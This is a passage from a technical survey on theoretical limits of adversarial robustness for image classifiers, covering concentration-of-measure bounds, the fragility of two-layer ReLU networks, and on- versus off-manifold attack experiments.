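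This limit applies even to a perfect classifier, unlike the limit on the spheres. A single smooth generator produces all the classes, so they meet in the latent space. A short move can therefore change the true class along with the classifier's answer. When the generator only approximates the real distribution, a similar bound on the mean distance holds, with an extra term for the approximation error.

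Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and compared the limit with distances that an attack found. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change class, as a fraction of the typical length of a latent vector or image.

| Where the attacker moves | Limit | VGG | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the latent space | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
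| Among generated images | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| In any direction | 0.10 | 0.00023 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 |

The latent limit follows from the formula with L = 1. A share of 25% requires a move of 0.158, which is about 1.6% of the length of a typical latent vector (√100 = 10). The networks are four to six times less robust than this limit allows. For images, they fall short of the limit by a factor of 12 to 21 when the altered image must also be a generated one, and by a factor of 50 to 500 when the change can be in any direction. Some of the gap for images may come from the estimate of L, which Fawzi and colleagues consider conservative.

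The limit is the same in the last two rows because no general theorem could make the last one much smaller. Given any classifier, one can build another that replaces its input with the nearest generated image and classifies that image instead. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance t, to x′. The generated image nearest to x′ is at most t from x′, because x is a generated image at that distance. The replacement is therefore within 2t of x. If no generated image within distance r of x has a different label, the attacker must move x at least r/2 to change the new classifier's label. Unconstrained robustness can therefore always be made at least half of the robustness among generated images.

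Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, gave each class its own generator. The classes then no longer have to meet, and the limit again depends on the classifier's error rate. With at least 5% error in every class and a perturbation of length L, robust accuracy can be at most 1 − Φ(−1.645 + 1), or 74%. On images generated to resemble MNIST and ImageNet, the trained networks were still far less robust than the theoretical maximum.

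### Spread-out data and a more general condition

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, work directly with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over all possible images. For any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the possible images, the share of inputs that are misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of a misclassification is at least

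1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If the class is spread evenly, U = 1 and a perturbation of 0.45 reaches 90% of it in any dimension. But U grows quickly as the images become less varied. If a class uses only half the range of each pixel value, U is 2ᴰ. With D = 3,072, the guaranteed perturbation becomes 18.4, which is too large to be useful when the CIFAR-10 benchmark size is 0.5. If the images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little noise to every image thickens the manifold, though U may still be huge.

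The formula is the same in ℓ∞, which makes the bound much weaker there, since changing every pixel by 0.45 is almost enough to turn an image grey. The bound cannot improve much, because an attacker facing a classifier that looks at only one pixel gains nothing from being allowed to change the others.

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether larger images are harder to defend, as the formula might suggest, by enlarging MNIST images as in the earlier pixel-copying example. They proved that the ℓ2 limit for all classifiers grows by the same factor as the images' length. Adversarially trained networks followed this scaling, and their accuracy dropped abruptly around a critical attack size, as the theory predicts for the limit. The researchers suspect that these networks are close to the limit, but a network well below it would scale the same way if it learned equivalent boundaries at each resolution.

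They also compared 56-by-56 MNIST with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of dimensions, and found CIFAR-10 networks far more vulnerable. They attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which would make U smaller.

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, covers many of these distributions with one condition, Talagrand's transport-cost inequality. It limits how far one must move probability to turn the data distribution into another one, according to how different the two are in information content. Gaussians, uniform distributions on spheres and smooth transformations of either all satisfy it, with a noise level σ in place of the standard deviation. Once ε exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/μ)), where μ is the error rate on a class, accuracy on that class is at most

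exp(−(ε − σ√(2 ln(1/μ)))² / 2σ²).

For σ = 1 and 1% error, the 10% threshold is at most 3.03 + 2.15 = 5.18. The exact Gaussian figure is 3.61, so the more general bound is about 44% higher. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), accuracy on MNIST also drops suddenly as the perturbation grows, although MNIST may not satisfy the condition.

Dohmatob's ℓ∞ version, which divides the critical size by √D, cannot hold for every classifier. If a classifier is wrong only when the first coordinate of a standard Gaussian input exceeds 2.33, an attacker must be able to change that coordinate by 3.61 to make the classifier wrong on 90% of inputs. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved that error regions of this kind, called half-spaces, are the best case for the classifier in ℓ∞ and that the limit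 does not shrink with dimension. They also showed that for Gaussians that vary more in some directions than in others, the ℓ2 limit is proportional to the standard deviation along the widest direction. If that standard deviation is 5, the limit rises from 3.61 to 18.0.

### Estimates from real images

Nobody knows the distribution of real images, so researchers have tried to measure its concentration from samples. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for a set of images that contains at least a chosen share of the data, such as 5%, and grows as little as possible when expanded to include everything within distance ε of it. A classifier that errs only on this set would have the highest possible robust accuracy for that error rate.

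One search for ℓ∞ covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. This set grows slowly when expanded if the boxes are far from the remaining images. Such a search may miss the set that grows least, so apart from sampling error, it can only underestimate the limit on robust accuracy. Prescott and colleagues later searched over half-spaces instead. On Gaussian test data with 5% error, where expansion should raise the error to 25.95%, the half-space search gave 26.37% and the box search gave 89.75%.

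The table compares both estimates with trained networks. The limits are estimates for error rates close to those of good classifiers.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | Limit or network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Limit, box search | 98.7% | 91.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Limit, half-space search | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Network by Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 89.3% |
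| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Limit, box search | 85.8% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Limit, half-space search | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Network by Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, April 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded from the box search that the MNIST network was close to the limit. The half-space search overturned that conclusion by finding an error set that hardly grows under perturbation. On CIFAR-10, even a perturbation of size 16/255 raises the error only from 5.2% to 7.3%. Concentration therefore does not force a classifier's error to reach the 10% threshold at perturbation sizes near those usually used in benchmarks.

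The ℓ2 results are similar. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space that contains 1% of the images and whose mean distance from the images is 6.59. The mean distance to an error was 1.3 for an ordinary network with 0.7% error and about 5.0 for the network by Mądry and colleagues. Both network figures are upper bounds from attacks.

### Labels and human vision

A half-space of images may be an unrealistic set of errors. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the concentration estimates ignore the labels. With two Gaussian clusters, one per class, the slowest-growing error set lies at the far end of a cluster, where any sensible classifier would be correct. Real classifiers make errors near the boundary between the classes. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that their robust classifier may be impossible to learn, because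 they construct it using the true labels.

Zhang and Evans therefore required the error set to contain ambiguous images. They measured ambiguity using labels that many people had given to the CIFAR-10 test set. An image's uncertainty score is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% choose "cat", the official label, and 30% choose "dog", the score is 0.6. The average score was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the errors of leading robust networks, and below 0.1 for the whole test set.

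With a minimum average of 0.17 and 8% clean error, the estimated limit at 8/255 fell from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time had 66% robust accuracy, and the current RobustBench leader has 73.7%, which closes about half the gap between 66% and 82%. The 82% limit applies only to classifiers whose errors are at least as ambiguous as the 0.17 minimum requires, and a better search could raise it.

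The stronger theorems are hard to reconcile with human vision. The result of Fawzi and colleagues applies to any way of assigning labels, including a person's. If people are hard to fool with small changes, then natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space. Fawzi and colleagues accept this conclusion and suggest that good models of images should have few latent dimensions or abrupt changes between classes. Their CIFAR-10 limit does not conflict with human vision, because it requires only that changes of 10% of an image's length can alter the answer for a quarter of the images.

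*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) reaches a compatible result by starting from the assumption that a robust classifier exists. At least one class must then have most of its probability in a region of very small volume. The paper calls such a class "concentrated", which is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, where small sets lie close to everything. Images near a low-dimensional manifold could meet this requirement, but meeting it does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists.

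Another possible reply is that people are less robust than they seem. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the limits for complex images may be far worse than intuition implies, and Fawzi and colleagues point out that their bounds concern the length of a perturbation, not its visibility. But the measured limits do not require this reply, because a ceiling of 93.7% on CIFAR-10 leaves plenty of room for an observer who is hard to fool.

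### Why a particular network fails

A limit on all classifiers explains a network's vulnerability only if the data satisfy the theorem's assumptions and the network is close to the limit. Both conditions hold for most of the networks trained on the concentric spheres, so those networks could become more robust only by making fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on clean images has 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, while the estimated limit is above 90%. Concentration cannot explain a gap that large, so the cause must be the network, its training or the difficulty of learning a better boundary.

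Explaining the gap requires assumptions about the network. For example, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetry to networks with random weights. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) separates the question of whether nearby failures exist from whether a given attack can find them.

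Fawzi and colleagues compared, on CIFAR-10, the smallest perturbation that defeats a network when the perturbed image must be one the generator can produce with the smallest in any direction. The first was 21 and 30 times as long as the second for the two normally trained networks, and about 4 times as long for the adversarially trained one. Replacing each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it would guarantee a ratio of at most 2, so the larger ratios come from how the networks behave on inputs that the generator does not produce, not from the data.

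## Bounds for trained two-layer networks along and away from the data

Theorists have worked out how a network's weights make it fragile in most detail for networks with two layers. Such a network computes

N(x) = Σ v_j · max(w_j · x + b_j, 0) (sum over the neurons j)

and assigns x to class +1 or −1 according to the sign of N(x). Each neuron has a weight vector w_j, a bias b_j and an output weight v_j. A neuron with v_j > 0 (a positive neuron) can only push the answer towards class +1, and one with v_j < 0 (a negative neuron) can only push it towards −1.

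### Random weights

Two-layer networks are already fragile at the random weights from which training starts. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) considered inputs of length √D and drew each first-layer weight from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/D. The size of the output and the length of its gradient are then both typically about 1. They proved that the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √D, so the network is nearly linear around the input. A single gradient step whose length does not grow with D is therefore enough to flip the output's sign. For an MNIST image rescaled to length √784 = 28, a step of length 1 or 2 would be 4% to 7% of the image's length.

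Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had already proved a similar result for deeper networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the corresponding claim for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

These proofs do not cover trained networks, but Daniely and Schacham ran one small experiment on networks of two to eight layers trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. With images rescaled to length 28, they found perturbations a few units long for most of the 1,000 images they attacked.

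### Training towards a large margin

Once a network classifies every training input correctly, it can still reduce its loss by making its weights larger. In this phase the direction of the weights settles down while their size keeps growing. Lyu and Li describe the limit in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). The weights θ approach the direction of a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the true minimum, of the problem

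minimise ‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input xᵢ.

Training thus favours a large output for weights of a given size. An input with a large output can still be close to the decision boundary, because the output may change quickly as the input moves.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) showed how much the two can differ. Its data form k clusters, each labelled +1 or −1, with nearly perpendicular centres μ of length √d. The data fill the whole space, so there is no dimension gap (D = d).

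A robust network for these data has one neuron per cluster, with weights 4μ/d and bias −2. At the centre of its own cluster, the neuron outputs 4 − 2 = 2. At the other centres its input is about −2, so it outputs 0. With d = 100 and exactly perpendicular centres, an attacker has to move an input at a centre by 7.1 to change its class, which is half the distance to the nearest centre of the other class. Frei and colleagues prove that for large d the attacker has to move nearly all inputs by more than √d/8.

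A linear classifier can also separate the clusters if its weight vector is the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label, divided by d. Its score is +1 or −1 at each centre, but its gradient has length √(k/d), so the boundary is only √(d/k) away, which is 2.0 when d = 100 and k = 25. The linear classifier responds to movement towards or away from all 25 centres at once, whereas the robust network responds to only one centre near any given input.

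Training produces something closer to the linear classifier. At a KKT point every weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs,

w_j = v_j · Σ λᵢ yᵢ φᵢⱼ xᵢ (sum over the training inputs i),

where λᵢ ≥ 0, and φᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is on for xᵢ and 0 if it is off. Frei and colleagues prove that all the clusters contribute to these sums to a similar degree. An ℓ2 perturbation of at most a constant times

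√(d / (c²k))

then defeats the network on nearly every input, where c is the share of clusters that carry the rarer label. The same direction works for all inputs, with opposite signs for the two classes, and for every network that training could converge to, whatever its width. The trained networks still classify new unperturbed inputs correctly.

That result describes the limit of infinite training time. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses a finite number of gradient steps on similar data and finds the same failure. The network learns to process all the positive clusters with one neuron and all the negative clusters with another. Perturbations of order √(d/k) defeat it, although a network robust to perturbations of order √d exists.

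The failure is more serious when there are more clusters, because a smaller perturbation is enough. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) object that the perturbation of Frei and colleagues is comparable in size to the signal, so a person could see it. That is right for a few clusters, since with k = 2 and c = 1/2 the formula gives √(2d), the full distance between two perpendicular centres. But if k grows in proportion to √d, which the theorem allows up to logarithmic factors, the perturbation is of order d^(1/4), far shorter than the signal length √d when d is large.

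### Weights that training never changes

A network can also be fragile because the data occupy fewer dimensions than the input space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, assume that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace of dimension d. They fix the output weights at random signs, omit the biases and train only the first layer.

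Each gradient step changes w_j by a weighted sum of training inputs. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so training never changes the part of w_j perpendicular to it. That part does not affect the loss, but an attacker can use it, like the second weight in the earlier two-dimensional example.

The attack adds up the perpendicular parts of all the negative neurons' weights and subtracts those of the positive neurons. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so moving along this sum raises the input of every negative neuron and lowers that of every positive one. If the answer was +1, a long enough step changes it to −1, and the opposite step works for the other class. The direction does not depend on x, only the length does. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most

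8√2 · (|N(x)| / s) · √(D/g)

is enough, where s is the share of all neurons that are on for x and push towards the wrong class.

The bound applies to almost no networks at the scale of standard image datasets. It requires g ≥ 32(m − 1) · ln(m²D) for a network with m neurons. With D = 784, as on MNIST, only a network with three neurons or fewer can satisfy this condition. A network with 100 neurons needs a gap of about 64,000. If a quarter of its neurons are active and push the output the wrong way, and |N(x)| = 1, the guaranteed perturbation has length about 45, which is 18% of the length of an input with coordinates of about 1 (255). Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on g as a technical limitation of their proof.

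Real images also do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 90% of the variance lies in the first 86 principal components for MNIST and the first 98 for CIFAR-10. The remaining 10% is spread over hundreds or thousands of directions, and training can change the weights along all of them, though perhaps slowly.

They propose two remedies, both aimed at the leftover weights:

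- **Smaller initial weights.** Dividing the usual standard deviation of 1/√D by √(2D) limits the off-manifold gradient at x to 1/√D.
- **ℓ2 regularisation.** Adding a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss shrinks the leftover weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size. With D = 784 and ηλ = 0.001, it takes about 3,700 steps to reach the same limit.

A small gradient at x does not prove that the boundary is far away, so they also measured distances with PGD. They trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the size of the off-manifold and unconstrained perturbations PGD needed to cross the boundary, but had almost no effect on perturbations confined to the data subspace. The large effect of the initial weights suggests that these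 networks were not fragile mainly because of what they learned about the data.

### Full convergence and finite training

Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights vanish at full convergence. Every weight vector is then a weighted sum of training inputs, which has no part perpendicular to the subspace. They conclude that the effect comes from large initial weights and stopping training too early.

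The two results are consistent if we distinguish absolute from relative size. In training without regularisation, the leftover weights do not shrink, but the other weights grow without limit, so the relative size of the leftover weights tends to zero. The formula of Melamed and colleagues reflects this, since it is proportional to |N(x)|, which also grows.

However, this growth is very slow. After T steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/T. On the inputs closest to the boundary it is also roughly e^(−|N|), so |N| grows like ln T. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore only about doubles the output and the guaranteed perturbation. Real training stops long before this growth makes the leftover weights negligible, unless they start small or regularisation removes them.

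Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that initial weights still matter in practice. In their later paper on inseparability, they argue that ordinary training does not converge, because gradient descent is slow in directions where the data vary little. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction of the loss, where the data vary a lot. If the variance off the manifold is 100 times smaller, learning there is roughly 100 times slower. Their proofs cover logistic regression and two-layer networks without ReLUs. If the argument carries over to ReLU networks, it weakens both their objection to Melamed and colleagues and their own theorem on the dimension gap, which assumes full convergence.

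### Clusters with random shifts

To get off-manifold fragility at convergence, Haldar and colleagues change the data. They start from the clusters of Frei and colleagues in d dimensions and embed them in D dimensions:

x̃ = M(μ + ξ) + ζ + ω.

Here μ is the cluster's centre, of length √d, and ξ is the input's deviation from it. As before, the matrix M has perpendicular unit columns, so it preserves lengths and angles. The noise ω has length at most 1. The shift ζ, which is new here, is a Gaussian vector with variance τ² in each of the D coordinates. Each cluster has its own shift, shared by all its inputs.

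Apart from the noise, each cluster lies on a flat d-dimensional sheet. The sheets are parallel, and the shifts move them apart. Each shift has length about τ√D, so the parameter τ controls how far the sheets move. This length is about √d, the same as the signal's, when τ² = d/D, but only about 1 when τ² = 1/D.

The shifts leave a trace in the weights. Splitting the KKT formula with M Mᵀ and P = I − M Mᵀ gives

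- on-manifold part: v_j · Σ λᵢ yᵢ φᵢⱼ [M(μ + ξᵢ) + M Mᵀ(ζ + ωᵢ)]
- off-manifold part: v_j · Σ λᵢ yᵢ φᵢⱼ P(ζ + ωᵢ)

with μ and ζ taken from the cluster of input i. If there are no shifts and no noise, the off-manifold part is zero, which is the objection to Melamed and colleagues in a formula. With shifts it survives however long training lasts. Haldar and colleagues call these parts "volatile biases", because within one cluster they add almost the same amount to a neuron's input every time, just as a bias does.

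The shifts still help the network identify the cluster, and therefore the label, because they differ between clusters. Off-manifold in this model means perpendicular to the sheets, and part of the distance between the two classes runs in that direction. An attacker who moves off the manifold is therefore partly replacing one cluster's shift with another's. This leaves the true class unchanged only if a person would ignore the shifts, which Haldar and colleagues assume by defining the signal as the d-dimensional part.

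### The four bounds and their proof

The theorem covers every typical input, meaning one with ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ √2 · ln d and ‖ω‖₂ ≤ 1. With high probability the trained network classifies all such inputs correctly, whatever the gap. But perturbations of the following sizes, up to constant factors, make it wrong:

| Direction | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | d / (c√(kgτ²)) | d√(2 ln 2g) / (cgτ) |
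| On-manifold | √(d / (c²k(2 + τ²))) | (√d + τ√(2 ln 2d)) / (c(2 + τ²)) |

The off-manifold proof uses the direction

u = Σ y · Pζ (sum over the k clusters),

which adds the shifts of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones. For an input of class +1 the attacker subtracts a multiple η of u, and for class −1 adds it. One direction for each class therefore fools every typical input, as in the theorem of Frei and colleagues.

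The proof then has four steps:

1. Shifts of different clusters are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared off-manifold length of about gτ². Moving along −u therefore lowers the input of every positive neuron and raises that of every negative one.
2. A first stretch of the move brings every negative neuron to the point of switching on, if it was off. From there on, each further step adds to its output.
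3. The network's output on a typical input is at most 2 in size. Two inputs from the same cluster have an inner product of about d, so a total weight of order 1/d per cluster is enough to produce such an output. With at least ck clusters of the opposite label, a move of η changes the output by about ηckgτ²/d.
4. Setting this change equal to a constant gives η of about d/(ckgτ²). The vector u has length of about √(kgτ²), and the product of the two is the ℓ2 bound in the table.

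The on-manifold proof is the same, except that M(μ) and the on-manifold parts of the shifts replace Pζ. For k ≥ 3 and small τ, its ℓ∞ bound is larger than the ℓ2 bound and so adds nothing. The bound is weak because one step replaces each centre's largest coordinate with the centre's length.

These upper bounds on the smallest perturbation hold for nearly every typical input, so they also bound the 10% attack threshold from above. Without the constants, however, no measured threshold could contradict them.

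### The bounds in numbers

The next table evaluates the formulas without their constants for d = 100, k = 2, c = 1/2 and τ² = d/D.

| D | Off-manifold ℓ2 | Off-manifold ℓ∞ | On-manifold ℓ2 | On-manifold ℓ∞ | Signal length √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20.0 | 9.21 | 8.94 | 9.84 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 14.5 | 1.91 | 9.88 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 14.2 | 0.65 | 9.99 | 10.2 | 10 |

The ℓ2 figures are fairly large. Signal and shift together put the two cluster centres about 20 apart, so an attacker can move halfway to the other cluster with a perturbation of only 10. Constants make the figures larger still. The proof gives a factor of at least about 20 for the off-manifold ℓ2 bound, so at D = 20,000 the perturbation the proof constructs has length about 280. The actual minimal perturbations may be far shorter.

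The ℓ2 threshold also depends only weakly on the gap. For τ² = d/D, the off-manifold ℓ2 formula equals √(D/g) · √d/(c√k), and the bound of Melamed and colleagues has the same factor √(D/g). This factor falls from 1.41 to 1.03 between the first two rows and can fall by at most another 3% after that. It is 1.02 for MNIST, where the gap is 750, and 1.004 for CIFAR-10, where the gap is 3,045. Under both theories, widening the gap further should hardly change the threshold for either dataset.

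The formula levels off at a value that depends on τ. For τ² = d/D this limit is √d/(c√k), or 14.1 here. For τ² = 1/D it is d/(c√k), or 141, and the values in the three rows would be 200, 145 and 142. Haldar and colleagues give d/(c√k) as the general limit, although they also allow longer shifts, for which the limit is √d times smaller. Shorter shifts make the bound weaker, and without any shifts it is infinite.

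Only the off-manifold ℓ∞ bound tends to zero, partly because the scale of the data changes too. If M spreads the signal evenly over all coordinates, a typical coordinate has size √(d/D), which falls from 0.71 to 0.07 between the first and last rows. As a multiple of this size, the bound is 13.0, 8.5 and 9.2, so it does not shrink towards zero. For images with a fixed pixel range, the bound's absolute size matters, but then the signal must not become fainter as D grows.

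A linear classifier gives exact lengths to compare with these. Suppose the centres and shifts are exactly perpendicular, there is no noise, and the weights are the difference between the two cluster centres. At D = 20,000, the distance to the boundary is 10.0 with no constraint, 14.1 along the manifold and 14.2 away from it. The off-manifold perturbation replaces the input's whole off-manifold shift with the other cluster's but leaves the input's own signal in place, so the score is an exact tie.

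The on-manifold share of the unconstrained perturbation is d(1 + τ²) / (d + Dτ²). For the three rows it is 75%, 53% and 50%, while the share for a random direction, d/D, falls from 50% to 0.5%. With τ² = 1/D the on-manifold share stays at about 99%. In this linear version, then, the share depends on how much of the difference between the classes lies off the manifold, and a wide gap alone does not push the attack off it.

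### Whether the assumptions can hold together

The table uses the formulas outside the range in which Haldar and colleagues proved them. Two of their assumptions pull τ in opposite directions.

The first half of assumption A4 requires the shifts to be long, so that their squared lengths dominate the random overlaps between them. As written, it amounts to

gτ² > 6.5 · (10k + 1)²,

which is about 2,870 for k = 2. In the table gτ² is between 50 and 99.5. Since gτ² is below d when τ² = d/D, that choice of τ needs d above 2,870 to satisfy the condition at all.

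Assumption A2 requires the shifts to be short. It limits a quantity Δ′, which bounds all the unwanted overlaps between inputs, to at most d/21. One term in Δ′ is about 4.83 · √d · ln d, or 222 for d = 100. That exceeds d itself, so no choice of τ or D can satisfy A2 at this intrinsic dimension, let alone at the 13 to 38 estimated for MNIST. Another term grows with the shift length τ√D and, for k = 2, forces it below 1% of the signal length √d. Haldar and colleagues write the requirement as τ² = O(d/D), which is correct but omits a constant smaller than 1/15,000.

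With this maximum, the off-manifold ℓ2 formula gives a length more than 170 times the signal length for k = 2, and an even larger multiple for larger k. So whenever A2 holds, the formula gives a length much greater than the distance from one cluster to the next, and the theorem as written never guarantees a short off-manifold perturbation in ℓ2.

Letting D grow with d fixed is compatible with some of the assumptions but not all of them:

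- **Off-manifold bounds.** These need A2 and only the first half of A4. For k = 2, both can hold once d is above roughly 79 million. D can then grow without limit as long as τ² shrinks in proportion to 1/D, which keeps gτ² nearly constant.
- **On-manifold bounds.** These also need the second half of A4, which requires dτ² to exceed about 2,870 · (2 ln d + 1). As D grows, A2 pushes τ² towards zero, and with d fixed dτ² goes to zero too. At some point the assumption fails.

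Together, the assumptions require d to be above two billion, and even at d = 10 billion, D can be at most about 42 billion. Haldar and colleagues compare the two kinds of attack in the limit where the gap between D and d keeps growing while the intrinsic dimension d stays fixed, but their full set of assumptions does not allow that limit.

Haldar and colleagues describe A4 as mild and suggest absorbing a constant into τ to satisfy it. This cannot work at realistic dimensions because a larger τ breaks A2. The assumptions become compatible if d grows with D. For example, if D = d^1.5, both hold for large enough d, and the off-manifold ℓ∞ bound still tends to zero, roughly as d^(−1/4). A sharper proof might also reduce the constants, since several steps use loose bounds. Until then, the formulas are best read as predictions about trends, and the paper's simulations at d = 100 test those trends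 rather than the theorem.

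## Experiments in which the data manifold or the dimension gap is controlled

Nobody knows the exact manifold on which real images lie, so splitting an attack on them into on-manifold and off-manifold parts relies on an estimate. With synthetic data, experimenters can choose the manifold, widen the dimension gap, and measure how the attack threshold changes.

### A simulation with a known manifold

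Haldar and colleagues generated data from their own model, clusters with random shifts, with d = 100 and a growing D. The simulation has six steps:

1. Draw the cluster centres from a standard Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, which gives each a length of about 10.
2. Draw 1,000 points, each consisting of a randomly chosen centre plus a Gaussian deviation of length about 1.
3. Embed the points in D dimensions with a D × 100 matrix M of Gaussian entries with variance 1/D.
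4. Add each cluster's shift, which has length about 10 in one set of runs (τ² = d/D) and about 1 in the other (τ² = 1/D).
5. Train a two-layer ReLU network with 2,000 neurons for 1,000 steps of gradient descent, each on the whole training set. Training accuracy is 100% in every setting.
6. Attack test points with 20-step PGD, and raise the attack size until accuracy falls to 10%.

They repeated the process ten times for each setting.

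The attack has three versions. The unrestricted attack follows the full gradient. The on-manifold attack first multiplies the gradient by M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, which keeps only the part along the embedded data, and the off-manifold attack keeps only the rest. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with weights (3, 4) and data along the first axis, the on-manifold attack would follow (3, 0) and the off-manifold attack (0, 4). The inverse is needed because the columns of a random M are only nearly perpendicular. M can stretch or shrink a signal by up to about 22% at D = 2,000 and about 7% at D = 20,000.

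Projecting the gradient onto chosen directions keeps an ℓ2 attack within them, because neither the steps nor the final rescaling leaves them. It does not keep an ℓ∞ attack within them if the attack uses PGD's usual sign step, because taking the signs of a vector along the manifold generally gives a vector that points partly off it. With a random embedding in many dimensions, about 36% of the squared length of such a step is off the manifold.

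### Comparison with the theorem

Haldar and colleagues present the thresholds as plots, so the comparison is between trends.

| As D grows, with d = 100 | Theorem | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold ℓ2 size | Falls, then levels off | Same trend |
| On-manifold ℓ2 size | Rises, then levels off | Same trend |
| Off-manifold ℓ∞ size | Tends to zero | Same trend |
| On-manifold ℓ∞ size | Levels off at a constant | Tends to zero |
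| On-manifold share of the unrestricted attack | No formula | Falls |

They trace the one disagreement to the random embedding. A random M spreads each intrinsic direction over all D coordinates, so an on-manifold perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length changes each coordinate less as D grows. The theorem's bound must hold for every M, including one that places the whole signal in the first 100 coordinates, where the change per coordinate would not shrink as D grows.

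The same argument weakens the agreement on the off-manifold ℓ∞ size. Haldar and colleagues find that multiplying the ℓ∞ thresholds by √D gives a trend similar to that for ℓ2, so most of the ℓ∞ decline is a change of scale and is little evidence about the network.

The ℓ2 trends are better evidence, but they do not show that the bounds are tight, which Haldar and colleagues set out to check. The theorem and PGD both give upper bounds on the smallest successful perturbation, so even when PGD finds one smaller than the theorem's bound, the true minimum could be anywhere below both. Only a certified lower bound could show that the minimum is close to the theorem's bound.

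A contradiction was also very unlikely because the proof's constants make its off-manifold perturbation about 20 times as long as the one that defeats a linear classifier on such data.

The simulation also does not meet the theorem's assumptions. An intrinsic dimension of 100 is too small for assumption A4 with either shift length, and the networks were trained for only 1,000 steps, not to full convergence. The matching trends suggest that the formulas describe more networks than the proof covers.

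### Thresholds in subspaces of different sizes

The on-manifold attacker always has 100 directions to work with and the off-manifold attacker has D − 100, so comparing their thresholds requires a baseline. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, 2023) studies how an attack's success depends on the number of directions available.

For a linear classifier with random weights, the on-manifold threshold in ℓ2 is √(g/d) times the off-manifold one. This ratio is 1 at D = 200, 4.4 at D = 2,000 and 14.1 at D = 20,000. A classifier that has learned nothing can therefore look far weaker off the manifold than on it. In the linear version of the shifted clusters, with shifts of length 10 and D = 20,000, the two thresholds are almost equal (14.1 and 14.2), so the classifier is much more sensitive to on-manifold directions than a random one.

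The fall in the on-manifold share should be interpreted with the same care, because in the linear version it occurs only with long shifts. If the share also fell with short shifts, the shifts could hardly be the cause. Haldar and colleagues describe the decline without separating short shifts from long ones, and their text and caption assign the plots to different shift lengths. They also call the plotted quantity both a proportion and a ratio of the on-manifold part to the off-manifold part, though the two rise and fall together.

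In a second set of runs, Haldar and colleagues fixed D at 2,000 and varied d. The networks became more robust as d grew, which they attribute to more on-manifold information. But the cluster centres have length about √d, so raising d from 100 to 400 also doubles the distance between clusters, while the dimension gap D − d only shrinks from 1,900 to 1,600. The off-manifold ℓ2 formula for long shifts is nearly proportional to √d, so its value would roughly double too. The result agrees with the formula, but most of the predicted change comes from moving the clusters apart.

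### Initial weights or learned shifts

Two explanations of off-manifold fragility could both apply to this simulation. Melamed and colleagues attribute it to random initial weights that training never changes, and Haldar and colleagues attribute it to the shifts, which the network learns. The clusters differ off the manifold only along their few shifts, so training leaves the initial weights unchanged in every other off-manifold direction.

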